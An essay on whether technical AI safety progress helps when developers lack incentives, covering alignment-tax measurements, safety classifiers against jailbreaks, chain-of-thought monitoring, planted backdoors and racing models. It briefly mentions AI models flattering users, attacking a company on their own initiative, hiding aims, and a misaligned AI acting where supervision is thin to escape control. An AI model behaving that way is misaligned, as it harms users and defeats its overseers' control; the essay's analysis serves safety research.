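# Whether technical alignment progress pays off without aligned developer incentives

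## The two conditions for avoiding an AI catastrophe

Many researchers believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in which humans die in vast numbers or permanently lose control of their future. To avoid one, someone has to know how to build powerful AI safely, and the people building it have to be willing to use that knowledge even when doing so means losing time, money or position. Technical safety research mostly addresses the first condition, while laws, liability rules, treaties and pressure from customers mostly affect the second. The two conditions interact because the value of a safety method depends on what developers do with it.

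Suppose a company is about to train a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans at almost everything. Its managers care about safety and would accept years of delay, but nobody knows how to keep such a system under control. If they go ahead, their good intentions will not prevent a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem since the 2000s, thinks the world is roughly in this position. In *The Problem*, its researchers write that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

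Michael Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that a company could skip an alignment method that exists, even if the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy. His title refers to a chart by the AI researcher Chris Olah on which "steam engine" is one of the lower levels of difficulty. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, had written that he expects developers to succeed in a world that easy, but Dickens disagrees. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769, decades after the first commercial steam pump, and left out the brakes because no earlier steam device had needed any. He allegedly drove it into a wall. Cugnot could recover from his mistake, but the builders of a superintelligence might not be able to recover from theirs.

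Dickens describes two ways to fail in the easy world. In the first, techniques that worked on the last model may break on the next one, for reasons the developers could fix if they had time to tinker with the new system. This is the same as the first case, since nobody yet has a method for the system at hand. The second scenario isolates motive. The leading developer knows how to align a superintelligence, but the work takes a while, and it rushes ahead because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants power. Dickens adds that no frontier company has credibly shown it would do the right thing in that position. He does not say how likely the rushed scenario is, which must depend a good deal on how long the safety work takes and how close the nearest rival is.

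### What the terms mean

*Technical ability* means that methods exist that would let a developer build and run a given AI system without catastrophe. It depends on the system, because a method that works for this year's model may fail on next year's. *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It is the best-known route to technical ability, though a developer might also confine a system or remove its dangerous skills. Alignment does not guarantee safety, because the user of an aligned system may intend harm.

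The *alignment tax* is the extra burden of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, includes money, developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. According to the entry, developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero. At the maximum, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, divided the tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

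*Willingness* is how much speed, money or performance a developer will give up to avoid catastrophe. It can come from outside pressure as well as conviction. A company counts as willing if its managers care nothing for safety but would lose their licence or their largest customers by neglecting it, while a company full of worried people may count as unwilling if its investors would replace them for slowing down. "Aligned incentives" therefore does not mean good character, and there is a standard economic reason why good character may not be enough. Krueger (2023) points out in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that safety is expensive and that protection against extinction is a common good. A developer that spends an extra year on safety bears the whole cost, while everyone alive shares the benefit, so developers left to themselves will invest too little. Leike similarly thought that companies in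 competitive markets could not afford a significant tax unless someone enforced the same standards on all of them.

### Where the distinction comes from

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, with the idea of the alignment tax and Paul Christiano with popularizing the term. In a 2019 talk quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He saw two ways of dealing with it. Researchers can reduce the tax, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing the ones that already are, or the relevant companies and governments can find the will to pay it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, divides the second route into persuading individual developers to pay and helping groups of them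 coordinate so that they can.

Christiano's overview also covered other problems. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the post that accompanied the talk, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted that it divided policy work into improving society's ability to pay technical taxes and helping society handle the effects of AI once it arrives. A world of perfectly aligned systems could still contain wars and tyrannies, and neither a method with a lower technical tax nor a more patient developer would resolve those.

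Christiano's earlier Arbital essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, roughly quantified the trade-off between the two conditions. He called a system *efficient* if it is as cheap and effective as any other that available technology allows, and *safe* if it applies its efforts as its users would want. He argued that the most serious danger goes away if developers can build systems that are both, however badly society coordinates, or if society coordinates perfectly to keep resources out of unsafe systems, however inefficient the safe ones are. Between these extremes, better technical solutions make up for weaker coordination, and vice versa.

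How much coordination can make up for depends on the size of the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems. Christiano thought there was a good chance that society could handle a 10% gap, but that it was pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. He estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the unsafe systems' share of influence by between 30 and 1,000 every decade, so even a few defectors would soon matter. Raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of full efficiency is therefore worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%, because only the first improvement makes the gap small enough for coordination to plausibly handle. Christiano acknowledged that the model is crude. It assumes that unsafe AI gradually diverts resources from its users, and a sudden takeover would leave much less room for a slightly imperfect social response.

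Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the same two conditions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that whether humans lose control of a model depends on careful training and the ability to look inside the model, and that much also depends on developers being "willing (or required)" to withhold a model that shows signs of trouble.

### Declining to build

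A willing developer that lacks an alignment method can still decline to build, so enough willingness could in principle prevent a catastrophe without any technical progress. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* briefly mentions this option alongside delay and extra testing, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Technical progress, however, always needs at least a little willingness, because a method does nothing until somebody pays for it and uses it.

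The asymmetry is easy to overrate, though. Declining to build a system is the largest sacrifice a developer can make for safety, because it gives up the system's entire benefit. A developer might refuse that but accept a 10% loss, and better alignment methods aim to make the smaller sacrifice sufficient. One developer's refusal also leaves its rivals free to continue, so abstention works only if every developer capable of building the system abstains until someone finds a way to align it. A method that required no sacrifice would need so little willingness that almost any developer might use it. Whether that is enough depends partly on how often developers neglect safeguards that already require little sacrifice, which is where the dispute over institutions begins.

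### Which condition is the bottleneck

MIRI thinks the missing condition is technical, because even a careful developer will fail if its methods do not work. *Have we already lost?*, an April 2026 assessment of the field, gives this view some support. It finds that the ambitious research agendas of 2024 have largely not succeeded, including efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks and to put alignment on a rigorous mathematical footing. Optimists answer that nobody needs a complete theory in advance. The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give anyone a decisive advantage. If he is right, ordinary engineering may be enough, but MIRI's worry stands if developers cannot recover from the first serious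 failure. Pessimism about methods is not by itself a reason to do more technical work, however. MIRI itself has moved from technical alignment to governance, which makes sense if a working method is too far off and the only remaining option is not to build.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist then at MIT, argued in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025) that the bottleneck for AI safety is institutional. He wrote that alignment is sufficient for safety only under two conditions: no catastrophe arises from the combined effects of many systems and organizations, and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He thought some reckless or malicious developers are almost inevitable once the technology spreads. He compared AI to nuclear technology, whose "alignment" is virtually solved because reactors reliably make energy and warheads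 reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to, yet the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons. Based on the history of conflict and engineering disasters, he also thought an AI catastrophe was very unlikely to come from people following the best safety practices of their day. His priorities were government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

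A commenter who works on technical alignment agreed that the chance was low but rejected the conclusion. He argued that to avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence or both devise adequate practices and make sure developers follow them. He thought all of these very hard. He compared the situation to virology, where some laboratories study dangerous viruses under inadequate precautions, yet inventing high-containment laboratories was not a waste of time. In his view, some people should make containment technology cheap and convenient, others should press laboratories to use it, and others still can argue against doing the research at all. Casper answered that he objected to focusing on alignment solutions out of proportion to their usefulness, not to the solutions existing. He also thought it more likely than not that people are already good enough at alignment.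 The commenter replied that this was a separate claim that deserved its own post.

The commenter's logic is stronger here. The fact that careless people cause most disasters does not show that careful people would have avoided them. If nine developers in ten were careless and the careful ones failed just as often, careless developers would cause nine catastrophes in ten even though care made no difference. The nuclear comparison has a similar gap, since it starts with a technology that engineers already know how to control. Casper does establish the narrower but still important point that a large danger can remain after the technical problem is solved.

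Another commenter in the thread doubted that today's institutional problems would last, because systems far more competent than humans would make most coordination problems easier to solve if people could control or align them. That may be true, but such systems can help only after someone has built one safely, and the willingness to do that has to come from the institutions that exist before then.

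By June 2026 Casper had firmer evidence of neglect, and he discussed several widely reported failures from the previous year or so in an interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively, sometimes to the point of coaching them in suicide. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler and later let users undress people in photographs. Casper said that by the end of 2023 researchers had understood the causes of the first two failures well enough to prevent them, and that preventing the third required no research, only a refusal to offer the function. For every catastrophe from a benevolent developer who follows best practice, he expects 10 or 100 from people who skip best practice or want to do harm.

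These cases are evidence against the hope that developers will adopt any safeguard that is cheap enough. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the companies could patch each fault after release, and Shapira's main objection was that developers would get no second attempt with a superintelligence. Casper thinks mistakes would be easier to recover from than that. He added that even a sudden takeover would most likely start with someone who had not used the available tools, but this again assumes that the tools would have worked.

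Others go further and argue that technical work can do harm when willingness is low. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, whether or not the system goes rogue, and that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that safety methods are optional without regulation, so cautious companies adopt them and slow down while reckless competitors pull ahead.

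Casper's own version rests on the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines could raise total coal consumption by making steam power cheaper. If alignment research makes powerful AI safer to deploy, or only makes it look safer, companies may deploy so much more of it that total risk rises. He called this plausible but did not estimate the size of the effect. The research does net harm only if the effect outweighs the added safety of each system. Still, he was fairly sure he would press a button to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He would spare work that strictly reduces what a system can do, such as his own research on suppressing dangerous capabilities, because it doesn't give companies a more powerful product to deploy.

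## When developers adopt a safety method that costs them something

The simplest way to combine the two conditions is to multiply them. Call W the chance that whoever builds a dangerous system is willing to build it safely, and A the chance that they are able to. Then

P(safe) = W × A

Suppose better methods raise A by 0.1. That adds 0.02 to the chance of safety if W is 0.2 and 0.08 if W is 0.8, so the same research helps four times as much when W is 0.8. Likewise, a gain in developers' willingness helps more when the methods are better. If either A or W could be raised by the same amount, raising the smaller one would therefore add more to the chance of safety.

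Multiplying the chance that a safety method works (W) by the chance that developers adopt it (A) gives the chance of safety only if the two are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, methods usually work and require few enough sacrifices that developers usually use them, so W and A are both 0.9. If it is hard, both are 0.1. W and A each average 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25, but the actual chance of safety is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41. The correlation could also be negative. If alarming failures make developers more cautious where methods are poor, A might be 0.9 when W is 0.1, and 0.1 when W is 0.9. The chance of safety would then be only 0.09.

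A bigger problem is that W isn't fixed, because the chance that a developer uses a safe method depends on what the method costs. Technical researchers can change that cost, so their work affects both numbers.

### Comparing willingness with the alignment tax

A better model replaces W with the rule that a developer uses a safety method if the alignment tax is no larger than the most the developer is willing to give up. The chance of safety is then the method's reliability multiplied by the chance that the first developer to build the system accepts the tax.

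Suppose three developers are equally likely to be first. One will accept a 5% slowdown for safety, another 15%, and the most cautious 40%. A safety method works 90% of the time and slows development by 30%. If the method fails or the winner does not use it, the result is a catastrophe.

| Change | Developers that use the method | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The one that accepts 40% | 0.30 |
| The method always works | The one that accepts 40% | 0.33 |
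| The method's cost falls to 10% | The ones that accept 15% and 40% | 0.60 |
| Every developer accepts 20 points more | The ones that now accept 35% and 60% | 0.60 |
| The cost falls to 10% and every developer accepts 20 points more | All three | 0.90 |

Raising the method's reliability from 90% to 100% adds only about 0.03 to the chance of safety, because two of the three developers never use it. The same improvement would add 0.10 if all three did. Cutting the method's cost doubles the chance of safety without changing any developer's attitude. Whether a developer adopts the method depends only on the gap between the cost it will accept and the method's cost, so cutting the cost by 20 points has the same effect as persuading every developer to accept 20 points more. Technical work that cuts the cost can therefore replace willingness, while work that only improves reliability helps only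 if developers are already willing to use the method.

Researchers may even do well to trade some reliability for a lower tax. In the example, a version with a 10% tax beats the original as long as it works more than 45% of the time. But lowering the tax doesn't always increase adoption. A cut from 30% to 16% would not, because the next developer accepts at most 15%. With many developers, adoption would rise in smaller steps, and a cut would help most where many of them have limits just below the current tax.

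Besides using invented numbers, the example makes strong assumptions. It assumes that there is only one dangerous system and that whoever builds it first determines the outcome for everyone. It treats the three developers as equally likely to be first, although the one that accepts a 30% slowdown would probably fall behind. It also holds each developer's limit fixed, though pressure from rivals may well lower it, and assumes that developers know how much the method would slow them down and how well it works. The assumption that an unprotected system always causes a catastrophe matters less. If catastrophe followed only half the time when the method failed or wasn't used, every gain in the table would be half as large, but their order would stay the same.

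The adoption rule itself agrees with what safety researchers report. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique if it is simple to add and reduces general capability only slightly. The paper's method adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, so it requires no new algorithm. Its effect on general capability was marginal.

### What alignment has cost in performance

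The best-known early measurements concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards answers that people rate highly. Canale (*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, 2026) recounts that RLHF made InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, worse at some standard language tasks, and that mixing ordinary training text back in reversed much of the decline. Later experiments found that performance fell in models below about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, but found an "alignment bonus" at 13 and 52 billion. For a while it looked as if the decline might disappear as models grew.

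Safety training can also weaken reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of the safety-test questions and averaged 63% on three tests of mathematics and science. Training on short, blunt refusals cut harmful answers to under 1%, but it also cut the mathematics and science average to 32%, below the 41% that the underlying model had scored before any reasoning training. Training on examples that reasoned at length before refusing lowered the average only to 56%, but the model still gave harmful answers 31% of the time. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points on the science test with these longer examples and became no safer.

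A loss of 31 points would make a model close to unsellable. But the experiment applied one crude round of training to a model that had already learned to reason, and a company with more time and data would presumably do better. Huang and colleagues guessed that a model loses fewer points when the training examples resemble its own writing. The longer examples came from a DeepSeek model, and a related DeepSeek model lost only one point when trained on them, though its harmful answers also fell only from 51% to 42%.

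*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this idea by rewriting safety examples to match the style of the model that would learn from them. This improved average reasoning accuracy over ordinary training by 30.2% on the dataset of blunt refusals and by 21.2% on another dataset, and the models stayed just as safe. The further an example was from the model's own style, the more reasoning ability the model lost. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) tries to avoid the loss by selecting moderately difficult examples and rewarding the model for answers that meet verifiable criteria.

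Researchers still disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as inevitable and observes that a slight loss remained even after the remedies it reviews. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the studies measure different things under different conditions, so they don't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The second view fits the evidence better, given how much the loss depends on the choice of training examples. The loss also depends on what researchers test. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment cut a small Qwen model's score in school mathematics from 82 to 66 but raised its truthfulness score from 56 to 61. A small Llama model lost only two points in mathematics and gained seven in truthfulness. Whether either model became worse overall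 depends on what its users want from it.

### Computing costs and delay

Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest case of researchers deliberately reducing the burden a safety method places on developers. The classifiers are additional AI models that read a conversation and block dangerous answers, particularly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) states that these drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

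Their first improvement was a single classifier that read each answer together with the question. It caught more attacks than two classifiers that read them separately, but it cost about 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, so the expensive one ran only on suspicious conversations. This, along with newer models and other engineering improvements, cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they replaced the front classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The finished system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. It is also harder to break. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design.

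A developer willing to spend only 5% more on computing would have rejected the original system but could easily afford the new one. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) describes Anthropic using classifiers before the cheaper design came out, so cost had not kept them out of use altogether. But Anthropic is unusually willing to pay for safety, and the lower cost matters more for companies that are less willing. The classifiers only stop users from misusing a model, so a model with aims of its own would need other safeguards.

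One such safeguard is for a person or another AI system to check a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found this much more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and final answers. It also found that a small model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one while being easier to monitor. OpenAI called the extra computing, or the slight loss of capability, a "monitorability tax" and wrote that developers might have to accept it as the stakes rise. The study did not count the extra time users would spend waiting.

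Less than nine months later, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had built part of its new model with a technique that passes the model's work repeatedly through the same layers without writing it out as text. Studies have found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. By those figures, a developer that insisted on having every step in writing would need two to ten times as much computing for the same performance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, so Astra's own saving may be smaller. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's tests nevertheless found a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". The architecture may not be the only cause, as Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for other reasons too.

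Astra illustrates how the alignment tax can rise when somebody invents a cheaper unsafe design, even if the safety method stays the same. Researchers who have cut the tax to 1% may then have to cut it again. The studies of safety training don't cover this possibility.

None of these studies measures delay before release, which Leike counted as a separate tax and which matters most in a race. The safety training in the experiment by Huang and colleagues took about ten minutes on eight chips, so such training would not hold up a release. Testing a model and repairing the faults it reveals could take far longer. The closest thing to a figure for the total burden is a remark by Amodei, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, that Anthropic faces enormous commercial pressure and that "we make it even harder for ourselves because we have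 all this safety stuff". He had a reason to advertise his company's sacrifices, but the remark suggests that Anthropic's safeguards cost more than they earn.

### Why the tax may rise as AI becomes more capable

All these figures come from systems that cannot yet take over the world. Nobody can measure the cost of a method that would align a superintelligence, because no such method exists. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt considers how the cost might change by asking how much investment in safety a technology needs at each level of capability. The safety tax is the ratio of that investment to the investment in capability, which includes research and the cost of running the finished system.

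Some technical problems need solving only once. Error-correcting codes, for example, protect a noisy signal with very little overhead, however much data engineers send. Computer security needs continual work because each advance in computing creates new weaknesses. Most technologies probably need a burst of expensive safety research followed by smaller, permanent spending. Cotton-Barratt thinks that whether society can coordinate to pay depends mostly on how high safety spending peaks relative to capability spending. A peak of no more than 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay for, while a peak of a thousand times capability spending would take very serious coordination. A peak is also harder to pay for if it is sudden or prolonged.

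In the adoption model, a developer whose limit is 15% will adopt every safeguard while the tax is 1%, 5% or 10%, then stop when it reaches 30%. Until then, its record would look excellent. Companies' adoption of low-tax safeguards is therefore weak evidence of what they will do when the tax is at its peak.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the safety tax to peak when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as humans would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret research laboratory, so he thinks relatively little safety work is needed to prevent them from causing an existential catastrophe. By the time AI is far beyond human level, researchers, many of them AI systems, should have worked out much of the theory of aligning it. In between, AI may speed up capability research much more than safety research, because capability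 progress is easier to score automatically. He described himself as "not super confident" in this picture.

A commenter, Will Aldred, doubted that the tax would fall afterwards. He put the chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at only 30% or 40%, even if it tried to do what its users wanted. He meant that it would not cause an existential catastrophe through bad reasoning about philosophical questions. Cotton-Barratt replied that working out how to make AI safe requires a weaker ability, which is good judgement on questions that have factual answers but are hard to test. He argued that developers can select for this ability in small experiments where they know the answers. If that selection fails to carry over to harder questions, the tax could stay high for much longer than Cotton-Barratt expects.

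There is some evidence on how safety effort grows with model size. Canale models the effort needed to keep a given fault below a fixed level as proportional to N^α, where N is the model's capability and α is measured. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to N, safety takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. For defending small text classifiers against attacks, α was 0.60. At that rate, a model ten times as large needs about four times the effort, so safety's share of the budget falls by about 60%.

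Canale then tested Qwen models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size (an exponent of −0.05), while the effort needed to correct expressions of risky attitudes grew with an exponent of 0.48. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to show whether the true exponent is above or below 1. These results are mildly encouraging, but the exponents may be higher for larger models. If total effort is the sum of several terms with different exponents, the fastest-growing term eventually dominates, even if it is too small to notice at first, so measurements on small models will tend to underestimate the exponent for large ones. In the Qwen experiments, the slopes for false answers and risky attitudes rose towards 1 at the larger sizes. Canale makes no claim about the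 most advanced systems.

### Spending heavily on the few dangerous tasks

Developers may be able to afford even a very expensive safety method if they use it only on actions that could lead to a catastrophe. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) points out that people who argue against expensive safety methods usually assume the methods would apply to everything an AI system does. If only 0.1% of actions could lead to a catastrophe, a developer could spend 100 times as much on each of those actions and raise its total costs by only about 10%.

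The extra money could pay for additional checks while the system works, or for a different model built for transparency and tested more thoroughly. To find the dangerous tasks, a developer could start with obvious ones, such as developing and deploying new frontier models. Gooen also suggests arranging work so that the danger is confined to a few places, much as companies let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else submit a request. He expects that if someone sold a highly reliable agent at 100 times the normal price today, customers would by default use it for some of their most important work.

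In the example of the three developers, this could lead two of them to adopt a method that none would otherwise adopt. If a method costs 100 times as much but needs to cover only one action in a thousand, its overall tax is 10%, which is within the limits of the developers that accept 15% and 40%. Research on safety methods that look far too expensive would then be worth doing.

However, the added cost depends heavily on how many actions are dangerous, because it is roughly their share multiplied by the extra cost of each. If 1% of actions are dangerous instead of 0.1%, making each one cost 100 times as much nearly doubles the total cost, though making each cost 10 times as much adds only 9%. The formula also leaves out the cost of sorting dangerous tasks from harmless ones, which can be most of the expense. In the intermediate design by Cunningham and colleagues, a cheaper classifier checked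 all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to an expensive one. That first check accounted for roughly 77% of the system's cost. The approach works in practice for one kind of danger, but only because the researchers replaced the first classifier with a nearly free probe, which made the total cost small.

A commenter on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked what the "top" tasks were the top of, and noted that companies already run classifiers on every prompt. Gooen answered that those mostly refuse openly hazardous requests, while he meant legitimate work in which a mistake would be terrible, such as managing a database for a nuclear weapons programme. He accepts that the idea fails if risk is spread widely across tasks, though he doesn't expect it to be. How risk is spread is crucial for a misaligned system, since an AI that wanted to escape control might choose to act during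 a dull task because its developers were not supervising it closely there. The proposal is more convincing for accidents, because where they happen does not depend on where the checks are.

### Whether customers make safety pay for itself

If customers will pay more for a safe system, the alignment tax could be negative. All three developers in the example would then use the method to make money, and the chance of safety would be 0.90 even if none of them would accept a loss for safety. The "alignment bonus" from RLHF is one such case, because a model that follows instructions is a better product and easier to control.

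Anthropic is the main evidence for this argument. Amodei told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and what businesses want, since "businesses value trust and reliability". A manager at Salesforce said its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. According to figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in 2025, Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from selling other software makers access to its models, while OpenAI, a much larger company, earned $2.9 billion.

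But it is hard to tell how much of this success came from safety. Kahn also reports that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did better at tasks they cared about, especially programming. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of the Americas, said the appeal was that the model does what the customer asked, which covers ordinary competence as much as protection against catastrophe. Rivals' models were considerably cheaper, so customers might become less loyal as differences in quality shrank. Fortune (2026) suggested that Amodei's constant talk of danger may be a problem for the company. His complaint that safety work adds to the commercial pressure is hard to reconcile with a tax that is negative overall, although some safeguards may still pay for themselves.

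The usual reply to the commercial argument is that markets reward developers for fixing failures that customers can see. Customers soon notice when a model invents facts or ignores instructions, and they can switch to another. They cannot tell whether a model that behaves well today would still do so if it had the chance to seize power. If two companies sold equally helpful models and only one had spent a year checking its model for hidden aims, buyers would have no reason to pay that company more. Customers may also like a fault, as many people like the kind of flattery GPT-4o gave.

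Canale's experiments include a small version of this problem. Besides correcting visible faults, he tried to remove a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. He could remove it with 128 to 256 training examples when he knew the trigger, but it survived in four of the five model sizes he tested when he did safety training without knowing the trigger. A customer who never used the trigger would not have noticed the backdoor.

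The Astra case is stronger evidence because market pressure seems to have worked against a safeguard. Kahn describes businesses complaining about their AI bills at the time OpenAI adopted the cheaper design. These businesses could see the price on every invoice, but few would read the model's reasoning to check for hidden intentions. Developers also have another commercial reason to make that reasoning less readable, because hiding part of it makes it harder for competitors to copy a model by training on its outputs.

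Accidents can reveal hidden faults. After several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to reconstruct what happened, and OpenAI said it was investing significant resources in real-time monitoring. Commercial pressure may therefore improve safety more if problems first appear in accidents that companies survive. It would offer little protection against a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop anyone from switching it off.

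## How competition changes the effort developers put into safety

The three developers in the example had fixed limits, but a real developer's limit probably depends on how close its rivals are. A developer with no competitors could spend an extra year on safety and still be the first to build a superintelligence, but one with a rival a month behind could not. Competition can therefore lead developers to skip safety methods that each would have used without rivals.

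### Why fear of catastrophe may not slow a developer

Suppose three companies, each worth $100 billion, are racing to build the same dangerous system. If one of them spent another month checking its system, the chance of a catastrophe that destroys all three would fall by one percentage point. The checks would save that company an expected $1 billion and its rivals another $2 billion, in addition to any benefit to everyone else. But the delay would cost the company $2 billion by making it less likely to dominate the market, so it skips the checks. Because one of the three will dominate the market in any case, the $2 billion it keeps by skipping them comes almost entirely from its rivals. The rivals reason the same way and skip their own checks. No company is then more likely to win than if all three had done the checks, and the chance of catastrophe is three percentage points higher.

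Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the term *hazard externality* for the danger that each company imposes on the others but does not take into account. The term covers only the companies' own losses and excludes the additional loss to the rest of humanity.

A manager who cared about everyone's survival would count the whole danger, but might still race if a rival was going to release its system anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who are about to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. If the winner takes everything, their payoffs are

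Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Suppose the chance that the system is aligned (π) is 0.5, the prize (V) is 100, the leader's investment (I) is 10, and the harm a catastrophe does to each player (D) is 1,000. The expected payoff is −460 for leading and −500 for following, so each player would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other deploy. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −4,960 and −5,000. Leading would still be better by 40, because D hurts both players equally and cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls the cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and a larger D widens it.

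The cancellation only works if the rival goes ahead whatever the player does. If the player's holding back led the rival to hold back too, both would get about zero, and a larger D would make restraint more attractive. Abraham, Kavner and Moon studied that earlier choice for RAND, an American research organization. As Tan describes their model, safe development can be stable if misalignment would harm the players more than going first could benefit them. RAND still expects incentives to favour acceleration until the players coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. A developer's expectations about its rivals may therefore matter more than its fear of catastrophe.

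Fear can even make a developer go faster. Suppose one player thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 50%. With D at 1,000, winning the race prevents an expected loss of 100, which is more than the expected prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. At most one of them can be right that his company is the safest. In this model, a safety advance that one developer keeps to itself gives that developer another reason to race, because it widens the gap between the two chances of success.

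Competition can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can release a system now, or test it privately and release it later. An early release gains market share, but it also shows the rival whether the technology is safe. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little, and eventually neither releases early. Unlike in Tan's model, waiting protects a firm, because an unsafe product creates a liability for the firm that released it. The firm can also withdraw the product before it does further harm. These assumptions fit faults like GPT-4o's flattery much better than a takeover that nobody survives.

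### How much safety the winner can afford

Developers also choose how carefully to build a system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

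Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, know both figures and have an enmity of 1. The stronger team would like a safety level of 1, but its score would be −0.2, and the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.7. If the stronger team cuts its safety to 0.6, the weaker team can still win with just under 0.3. The weaker team gives up only when the stronger team goes down to 0.3, because winning would then require taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. So the stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

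With an enmity of 0.5, the weaker team has less to gain from winning and stops competing sooner. The stronger team can keep its safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the winner's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the next team and e is the enmity.

Extra teams tend to shrink the lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average chances of disaster, depending on what the teams know about each other:

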